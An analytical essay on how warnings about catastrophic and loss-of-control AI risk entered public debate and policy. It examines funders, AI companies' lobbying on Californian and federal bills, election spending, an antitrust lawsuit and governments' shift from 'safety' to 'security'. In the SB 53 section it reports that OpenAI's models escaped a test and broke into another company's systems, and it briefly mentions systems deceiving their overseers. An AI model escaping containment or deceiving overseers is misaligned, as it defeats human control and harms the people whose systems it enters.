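If a community outside politics built the agenda, its members should appear in public debate more often than politicians do. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in Sweden, where parties have traditionally done much to shape opinion. A search of newspaper opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in business 15, politicians 14, non-governmental organisations 10, and mixed teams from business and universities 4. The paper concludes that an academic elite is leading the debate.

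Most of that elite did not write about catastrophe. Only 11 of the 74 pieces had long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats, as a core argument. Another 31 focused on short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and 32 made no core argument about risk. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. No computer scientist wrote one either, while a single mathematician wrote four. (The published breakdown by author is off by one or two pieces for every group except academics, too little to change this picture.)

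The Swedish study therefore supports only part of the sociological account. People outside party politics did lead, but most of them were not spreading the ideas that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The study also sorts authors by employer, which hides any ties to the community. It would count Max Tegmark, a physics professor whom Swedish media sometimes consult, simply as an academic, even though he initiated the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

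Attention within the community was shifting. Another group of researchers analysed 884 posts about AI risk and alignment on LessWrong, founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They distinguished "abstract" posts, in which the danger comes from AI itself, from "tangible" ones, which mostly concern people misusing current systems. This distinction is close to the one between loss of control and misuse. Their software compared each post with 32 model sentences for each type and matched human readers' agreed judgement on 85% of 40 test posts.

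The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT came out, though abstract risks remained the more common subject. On a more cautious measure, which ignores the least certain classifications, the average post moved toward tangible risks by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium change. A similar comparison for GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave a smaller shift of 0.29. The timing suggests that the community was reacting to products anyone could try, as well as shaping how others saw them, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

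The researchers also argue that the forum has one shared discussion instead of two camps, because 94% of its authors wrote both kinds of post if doubtful classifications are included. This figure is hard to believe, since with 454 authors and about 900 posts, almost everyone would have had to write exactly two posts, one of each kind. On the strictest measure, only 2.3% of authors wrote both. The study is better evidence that the forum's attention moved than that its members thought of the two risks together.

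### Replies to the sociological account

Funding affects which questions researchers ask, but it doesn't settle whether their claims are true. If donors fear catastrophe, researchers will write more papers about it, so the number of papers is poor evidence of the danger. The results of each study still have to be judged on their merits. Coefficient Giving also supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, and the vaccine's effect on children doesn't depend on the donor.

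Some scientists reached similar views independently of the funded community. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient. He wrote this about four decades before the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe began to form. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2024 that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. His warning is weaker evidence of independence, since the community's ideas were widely known by then. Both warnings help to show that the worry about losing control has other origins, but they don't explain why officials came to list it beside misuse and accidents.

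The field is also less united than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but McLean found more opposition to such standard views than expected. Seventeen people can't represent a whole field, though, and a discourse coalition can survive such disagreement.

In 2026 some opponents turned this account into an accusation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern. In October The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI development. Much of its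 evidence is shared funders, past jobs, political donations and old forum accounts. These show that the people involved were connected, which they rarely hide, but not that they followed a plan.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to the field, who worry more about narrow thinking than about conspiracy. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers, donors and company staff who live and work near one another and may mistake groupthink for truth. It quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in one technique for examining models' inner workings "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can challenge their claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026),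 which comes from further outside the field, objects that AI companies' safety frameworks, which draw on the community's ideas about catastrophe, are designed internally without democratic deliberation.

New wealth could make this narrowness matter more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given. Some of it may go to causes outside AI. In July 2026, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most with similar ideas about tactics. Leicht fears that donors will either give these groups more than they can use well, provoking a backlash, or hold their money back for lack of alternatives.

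## The view that the storyline serves AI companies

Other critics focus on the companies that build AI rather than on donors and researchers. The heads of three of these companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and few industries give such warnings about their own products.

Critics argue that the storyline benefits AI companies in four ways. First, a product that could end civilisation must be powerful, so warning about it also advertises it to investors. Second, if the danger is new and technical, ministers need advice from the few people who understand the systems, many of whom work for the companies. Third, those advisers can recommend rules that their own firms can easily afford but a start-up might not, such as requiring a safety team and an outside review. Fourth, a parliament that spends its time on machines that might escape has less time to deal with hiring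 software that discriminates today. The companies could benefit in all four ways even if the warnings were true and the executives sincere.

The worry about rules concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. During a dispute over a California bill, Fortune (2024) described the fear that regulation would serve a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, at the expense of competition or the public.

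### The tobacco method in reverse

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives draw attention to harm that has not happened yet, which makes current harm look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He contrasts this with the tobacco industry's approach. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down its risk of catastrophe.

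Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Official documents he cites from 2016 and 2021 never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. But von der Leyen's September 2023 speech included the extinction warning and, seconds later, praise for voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

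The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT's release only months before the moratorium letter also changed what politicians, journalists and scientists talked about. And the letter came from a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. Kayser-Bril's conclusion is milder than his title. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the message and pushed ahead with it than that they agreed on it at a secret meeting.

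### How companies write about safety

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven terms, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, all gathered by July 2025, include 38 updates on matters such as policies and committees, 28 opinion or interpretive pieces and 9 help or research pages. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language establishes authority and makes some arrangements look normal. Two of them developed a list of themes from samples, and one of the two then applied it to every document.

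They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who answers for harm that has already happened. The companies welcome regulation but also try to limit it. Anthropic wants rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advises governments to be cautious about liability. All three also present themselves as indispensable. OpenAI, for example, argues that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it also has to be at the cutting edge of the technology. Comparisons with nuclear power stations and test flights make AI seem dangerous but manageable under expert supervision.

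This supports the idea that companies cast themselves as indispensable advisers. It is weaker support for the charge that they distract from present harms, because the same documents list bias, toxicity and misinformation beside bioweapons and systems that deceive their overseers. The companies have helped to join all these risks in one list. De and colleagues think that these lists often imply which harms to prioritise, but other readers might judge the emphasis differently. The sample has no texts from other industries for comparison, and published pages can't show why a company wrote them.

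### Benefit, motive and necessity

Critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that companies benefit from the storyline, that they spread it in order to benefit, and that it would not have spread without them.

To show that the storyline benefits AI companies, one has to compare their position with what it would have been without the storyline. Rising investment and invitations to summits are not enough evidence, since the maker of a hugely popular chatbot would probably have had both anyway. The storyline can also hurt companies, because a legislator who believes in the danger has a reason to demand audits, liability and limits on what companies may build.

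Proving motive requires evidence comparable to a record of the 1953 meeting, such as internal messages in which executives discuss the danger as a means to an end. Conduct that only such a motive could explain would also be enough. Calling for a pause and then continuing development may look like such conduct, but an executive who truly feared the technology might also continue, for fear that a less careful rival would get ahead. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

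AI companies may have enlarged and sped up a storyline they did not start. Norbert Wiener's warning and Open Philanthropy's first grants came well before ChatGPT, and non-profits organised both of the famous open letters of 2023. Company executives mostly added their fame, but a statement signed only by professors would probably have made fewer headlines.

### Two Californian bills

Companies' positions on bills are a better test of their motives than their speeches, because complying with rules costs money. California's SB 1047, which the legislature debated in 2024, was aimed at catastrophic risks. According to Fortune (2024), it would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, report security incidents and protect their systems from hackers. It would also have made them liable if their software ran out of control. If companies had talked about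 catastrophe in order to get rules like these, they should have welcomed the bill.

The AI industry split over California's Senate Bill 1047. OpenAI opposed it in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted federal policy rather than "a patchwork of state laws". After the bill was amended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

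OpenAI's opposition to the bill counts against the idea that it wanted strict rules on catastrophic risks to keep out competitors. It fits better with a suspicion former employees voiced in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed. A company that wanted to look responsible without being bound by rules would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely preferred a federal law.

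The milder SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, gave companies less to oppose. According to a California State Senate press release, it codified commitments that large developers had already made voluntarily. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill lost its independent audits as Wiener narrowed it to meet opposition. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill but still preferred federal rules. Amodei approved of its distinction between large and small companies, and told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it. OpenAI was less enthusiastic, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

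SB 53 is a fairly good example of how companies might benefit. A company that already publishes a safety plan has little extra work to do when the law requires one, while a large rival without a plan has to write and publish one. But having little extra work doesn't prove that the company supported the law for that reason.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring closer monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, presents the request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more cautiously calls it a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's 2025 letter did not mention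 SB 53 by name.

Kimura, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs would fall on smaller, newer developers and could build a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI had itself warned about burdens on small companies a year earlier. Kimura's point matters for fast-growing start-ups, but SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, so most small firms would not have to meet them.

By September OpenAI was supporting four more California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. They covered independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, screening against biological threats, and children's use of companion chatbots. The last addresses a present harm, which fits poorly with the theory that companies talk about catastrophe to keep such harms off the agenda.

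OpenAI may still have tried to shape the rules on children in its favour. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged the company to withdraw a ballot measure on child safety. The coalition argued that the measure protected OpenAI, partly by limiting families' ability to sue. If the coalition is right, a company can pursue regulatory capture without a storyline about extinction.

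### Federal rules and election money

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters to companies because it decides how many sets of rules they face. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for it mainly on cost. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The calculation does not draw on fears of catastrophe, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

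OpenAI's position is less clear. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws prepare the way for a national standard. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign for a national framework that would override state rules. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) finds these positions consistent, given that OpenAI has also asked for mandatory federal rules. On this reading, the company cares more about who writes the rules than about which government acts.

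A proposal in Congress comes closest to trading rules on present harms for rules on future ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Those laws include California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of its law on watermarking AI content. The federal duties that might replace them are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill about severe risks. According to one congressman, large developers already support some of the bill's main tools, such as disclosure and outside audits. Their support is not evidence that they asked for the trade. In November, the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive.

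In the 2026 congressional elections, AI money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, which Brockman, Andreessen and other technology investors fund, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in the state in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

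Donations from executives are not the same as company policy. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Still, if the storyline served the whole industry, some of its richest investors would have little reason to spend so much to defeat a politician who had acted on it. The claim is more plausible about Anthropic alone, which presents itself as a careful developer and already follows many of the practices that stricter laws would require.

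### The distraction argument, step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic reply to the charge that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. It quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those making a version of that charge. He said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. A company that wants no rules for frontier models can also benefit from a focus on present harms.

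Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from harm today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

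Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have prompted both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on current problems.

They accept that AI executives are prominent, but note that academics and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while minimising risks. They conclude that power and resources explain why AI executives are prominent better than talk of extinction does. Kayser-Bril starts from the same history but infers that AI companies have invented a new strategy. The comparison with tobacco is consistent with both readings, so it can't show which is right.

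Their evidence on public discussion is thinner. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company may apologise for a scandal it cannot ignore and still prefer to talk about the future. It can also restrict what its employees say while its chief executive warns the public.

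They point out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. This is strong evidence that politicians kept addressing present harms, though it doesn't show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The second premise holds only if attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is not always so, and that a large risk may lead people to consider many smaller ones. They allow for some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they find the distraction claim largely unsupported.

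Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They are right that critics have rarely shown cause and effect, but the effect may still exist. Survey experiments can test whether reading about catastrophe lowers people's concern about present harms, but not how a legislature divides its time. The reply also does not refute much of the capture argument, since companies could gain favourable rules on frontier models even if nobody lost interest in bias.

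### A slowdown as collusion

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Six days earlier Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow AI development together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs allege that this was an illegal agreement among competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

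Critics such as Kayser-Bril often suspect executives because they called for a pause and kept racing, whereas the lawsuit's plaintiffs object that they might really stop. Rivals can profit from a joint slowdown because each saves some of the cost of keeping up. But CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* notes that Amodei had raised the legal problem in the essay itself and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Cartels don't usually do this, although an open agreement can also break antitrust law.

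Opponents of AI companies can also use the storyline. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. His clients and the executives they are suing describe the same danger but disagree about who should manage it.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, but the judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling does not decide whether the companies made an agreement. If the case reaches the stage at which they must hand over internal documents, those documents could provide evidence about motive that public statements cannot.

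## The view that governments adopted the storyline for reasons of their own

Another account of consolidation gives the main role to officials rather than donors or executives, because only governments can host a summit of heads of state or found a public institute. On this view, ministers wanted influence abroad, economic growth and a quick answer to public alarm, and speaking of one large threat from advanced AI helped them pursue these goals. Researchers and companies offered the ideas, while governments decided which to adopt and when to drop them. If this account is right, a government's list of AI risks should change when its political needs change, even if the evidence about the risks has not.

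### American priorities before ChatGPT

Schiff's study of 63 US federal documents ends in 2020, so it shows what officials wanted before the alarm over AI in 2023. Schiff labelled the problems, solutions and frames in each relevant paragraph of about 2,300 pages. The most common problem was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. That problem, skills shortages, the performance of AI systems and security together made up 44% of all the problems labelled. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16%.

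The list also included misuse by hostile actors, safety and reliability, so officials had heard of these dangers before 2023. Because Schiff counted them separately, the study can't show how often a document linked them. The documents said little about catastrophe and hardly mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's widely reported warnings about AI. Nearly 96% of the events that officials cited concerned matters such as technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry.

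The solutions were just as familiar. The four most common kinds made up 53% of the total and included cooperation, mostly between government and industry. Risk assessments and standards were in the next most common group, and a government could later apply these to catastrophic risks without inventing a new tool.

Officials also tended to fit new worries into old goals. Innovation appeared as a frame in 59 documents and ethics in 57, but innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The Department of Commerce, for example, worried that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI. Individual agencies also narrowed ethical aims to suit their own work, so the road safety agency addressed the cybersecurity of self-driving cars but not inequality. Many more agencies would have been ready to take up a threat to national security. Schiff coded all the documents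 alone and looked almost entirely at the executive branch, so the figures are only a rough guide to what officials wrote and don't show what Congress thought.

### Britain before and after ChatGPT

Britain is a better test, because its policy changed within a year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the earlier approach through official reports. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and judged the real risks "far more mundane". It also proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but this had no immediate effect on policy. The National AI Strategy of 2021 discussed catastrophic risks only in a section near the end, and in a July 2022 policy paper the government asked regulators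 to focus on high-risk concerns instead of hypothetical ones.

The idea of a British summit was thus about five years older than the summit itself, and a prime minister had already talked about killer machines, but there had been no sense of urgency. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis after the release of ChatGPT and similar models, when AI came to look like a threat to humanity. In Kingdon's terms, the new models opened a policy window, which allowed the old proposal for a summit to go ahead with a new subject.

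In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of leading AI companies to discuss risks that ranged from disinformation to existential threats. His government put £100 million into a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* says the government modelled it on the team that had made quick bets and spent money under uncertainty to secure Covid vaccines. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests powerful models.

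Sunak grouped the risks together in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to Byline Times (2023), he briefly mentioned bias, then described how AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, how terrorists could use it, and how humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk right now. CSIS notes that his government had limited the summit's scope to the safety of general-purpose models at the research frontier. This scope excluded hospital software and hiring programs.

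Ritchie and colleagues point out that even after this change Britain, unlike the European Union, did not regulate the development of frontier models. Labour promised to do so when it won the 2024 election, but had not by July 2025. The government showed that it was acting by holding a summit and setting up an institute, while it placed no new legal duties on companies and kept its light-touch policy of 2022. A narrower worry, such as discrimination in hiring, would have led more directly to the awkward question of whether existing law was good enough.

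Sunak may also have had personal reasons. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that he wanted a lasting legacy and perhaps a distraction from problems at home, which could explain why he rushed to hold a summit before Britain had settled its own rules. But it also thought he should be taken at his word, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. Any British prime minister would have had a further reason to hold one. As Ritchie and colleagues observe, Britain lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, and it could stand out by hosting talks on a danger that no other country had taken the lead on. Other bodies were also active at the time. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* studies the summit alongside a process in the G7 group of rich democracies and reports from the OECD.

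The origin of the ideas is less clear in the British case. Sunak consulted company heads before he settled on his policy, and people from the AI safety community took jobs in the civil service. Ritchie and colleagues were also close to the subject. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung was a lead author of the July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI. There is good evidence that officials chose the timing and form of the response, but the joint list of risks had already been circulating among researchers for months.

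Officials also chose whom the policy was meant to serve. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) notes that Britain tasked its new body with ensuring AI safety in the public interest, and that both "the public" and its "interests" are hard to define. Such vague terms can make particular activities look legitimate. Cheung also wants governments to consider less dramatic effects, such as how public debate changes when people increasingly deal with programs instead of each other.

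### From "safety" to "security"

The third summit in the series took place in Paris in February 2025 under the name AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, who told the audience he was not there to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's statement, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain as following America's new priorities. In RUSI's commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a participant admits that many in the AI safety community had underestimated how fast politics was changing. Their surprise suggests that the community did not control the agenda.

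Days later, on 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Opinio Juris reports that the institute had until then tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, their ability to manipulate people, the strength of their safeguards and their effects on society. The government's announcement still covered weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave more prominence to crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and introduced a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

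The announcement's main examples all involved people using AI to do harm, and loss of control was not among them. But Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and it continued to work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund of about £15 million. The change of name therefore did not mean that the institute had dropped the risk.

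The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test for what he called demonstrable risks, namely cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and malign influence in rivals' AI systems, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. He did not mention bias or loss of control in his statement. The possibility that an AI system might secretly work against its users, one of the oldest worries about misaligned AI, was now treated as a foreign threat.

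Both governments kept the part of the storyline that their security agencies could already handle. The evidence about loss of control had not weakened between the Bletchley summit and these announcements, but the United States had a new president, and the British government wanted good relations with him. The change therefore fits the governmental account better than either rival account, though a company that disliked regulation would also have welcomed it.

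### A language of threat and a language of risk

To securitise AI is to present it as a matter of survival. A speaker who does this has to choose what needs protecting, such as a nation or all of humanity, and what threatens it, such as a rival state, a terrorist or AI itself. Two politicians can therefore both call AI a security issue and want opposite policies.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studies these choices in 25 American "speech acts", or statements by people or bodies with the authority to shape debate. The texts came from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. The paper labels passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and examines which codes appear together.

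The 25 texts contained two ways of talking about security. In the language of threat, a speaker names an enemy and calls for urgent action, which can justify secrecy and freedom from ordinary limits. In the language of risk, a speaker describes conditions that might lead to harm, which justifies precautions, safety margins and continuous supervision. Two of the texts fell outside both and belonged to normal politics, in which people trade safety against other goods, as they do with speed limits.

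The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Military matters made up 10.7% of the codings in the report and 1.6% in the order, while regulation made up 3.3% and 20.3%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that each body's job explains much of the difference, because a defence commission looks for adversaries while a White House office looks for things to regulate. They also considered party politics, since most of the threat language dated from Donald Trump's first term, but one of Trump's orders read more like the language of risk.

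The difference has practical consequences. Biden's order required developers of very large models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as normal politics, similar to what governments ask of drug companies and aircraft makers. They think a government that wanted to register and control every system above some level of capability would probably have to securitise AI first. The language of threat has also supported plans to build AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most tasks, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

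Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk but think it has a drawback too, because it can make people feel permanently insecure. Their study is small, and they selected the texts. It also measures what speakers said, not whether their audiences accepted it, so it can't show whether a report full of references to China persuaded Congress or was even read.

### Why great powers rarely protect humanity together

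The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, sets out a theory of "macrosecuritization failure". Macrosecuritization means presenting something as a threat to a group larger than a state, in this case humanity. No world government can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They hear two stories about the same danger, either that humanity has to protect itself from a technology, which calls for mutual restraint, or that a nation has to protect itself from rivals who might get the technology first, which calls for speed. When the second story prevails, states fear their rivals more than the danger they share.

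Sears named three things that help determine which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what leaders believe about the threat. His classic example of failure is atomic energy. After the first bombs, many scientists and politicians wanted international control. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), recounts that President Truman was only half persuaded and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had formed around the bomb, and giving it up had become very difficult. The article suggests AI might follow the same course.

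Sears counted biological weapons as a success because the great powers agreed to ban them in a convention negotiated between 1968 and 1972. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions this, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also suggests that Sears might have added the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an example of cooperation. With so few cases, reclassifying or adding one or two changes the pattern a good deal.

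AI was one of the three cases in the dissertation. Sears died in March 2023, before the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and the founding of either institute, so later events are a fair test of his theory. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but this doesn't contradict the theory. Sears counted a response as a success only if it was big enough to reduce the danger, and a declaration without binding duties falls well short. The events of 2025 are close to what he would have expected. As American leaders came to see AI mainly as a contest with China, the center that had studied its dangers took on the job of examining foreign models.

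In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but ask whether a policy based on that connection would safeguard humanity or merely spread power across the globe. The strongest states would be the most likely to carry out any extraordinary measures.

### What a security frame shuts out and lets in

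Critics argue that framing AI risks as a matter of "security" poorly serves anyone who worries about more than terrorists and spies. In their view, it keeps misuse by enemies on the agenda but pushes out bias, ordinary malfunctions and anything a country's own companies might do wrong. They say it also encourages rivalry, which could make loss of control more likely by giving developers less time for caution.

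*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case against Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that the United States had to win. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger from AI itself. According to the post, such writing helps to create the race it describes, because governments that believe AI supremacy is essential to survival will speed up even if no rival is close. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention an even worse possibility, that a country might attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival from getting too far ahead.

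Supporters of a security frame reply that a government can protect everyone for selfish reasons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears biological attack and so requires its AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes people in other countries safer. If America made companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. Similarly, the United States gave up its own biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

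Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on extreme risks, makes a similar argument about persuading officials who have lost interest in safety. A government that cares about growth or defence may still pay for experts who can assess what new models can do, and for plans to respond to a large AI-assisted cyberattack. Both would also help if the danger turned out to be loss of control. Whittlestone considers integrity vital in this work, so the policies must actually serve growth or defence, and advocates should not use those goals as a pretext for safety measures.

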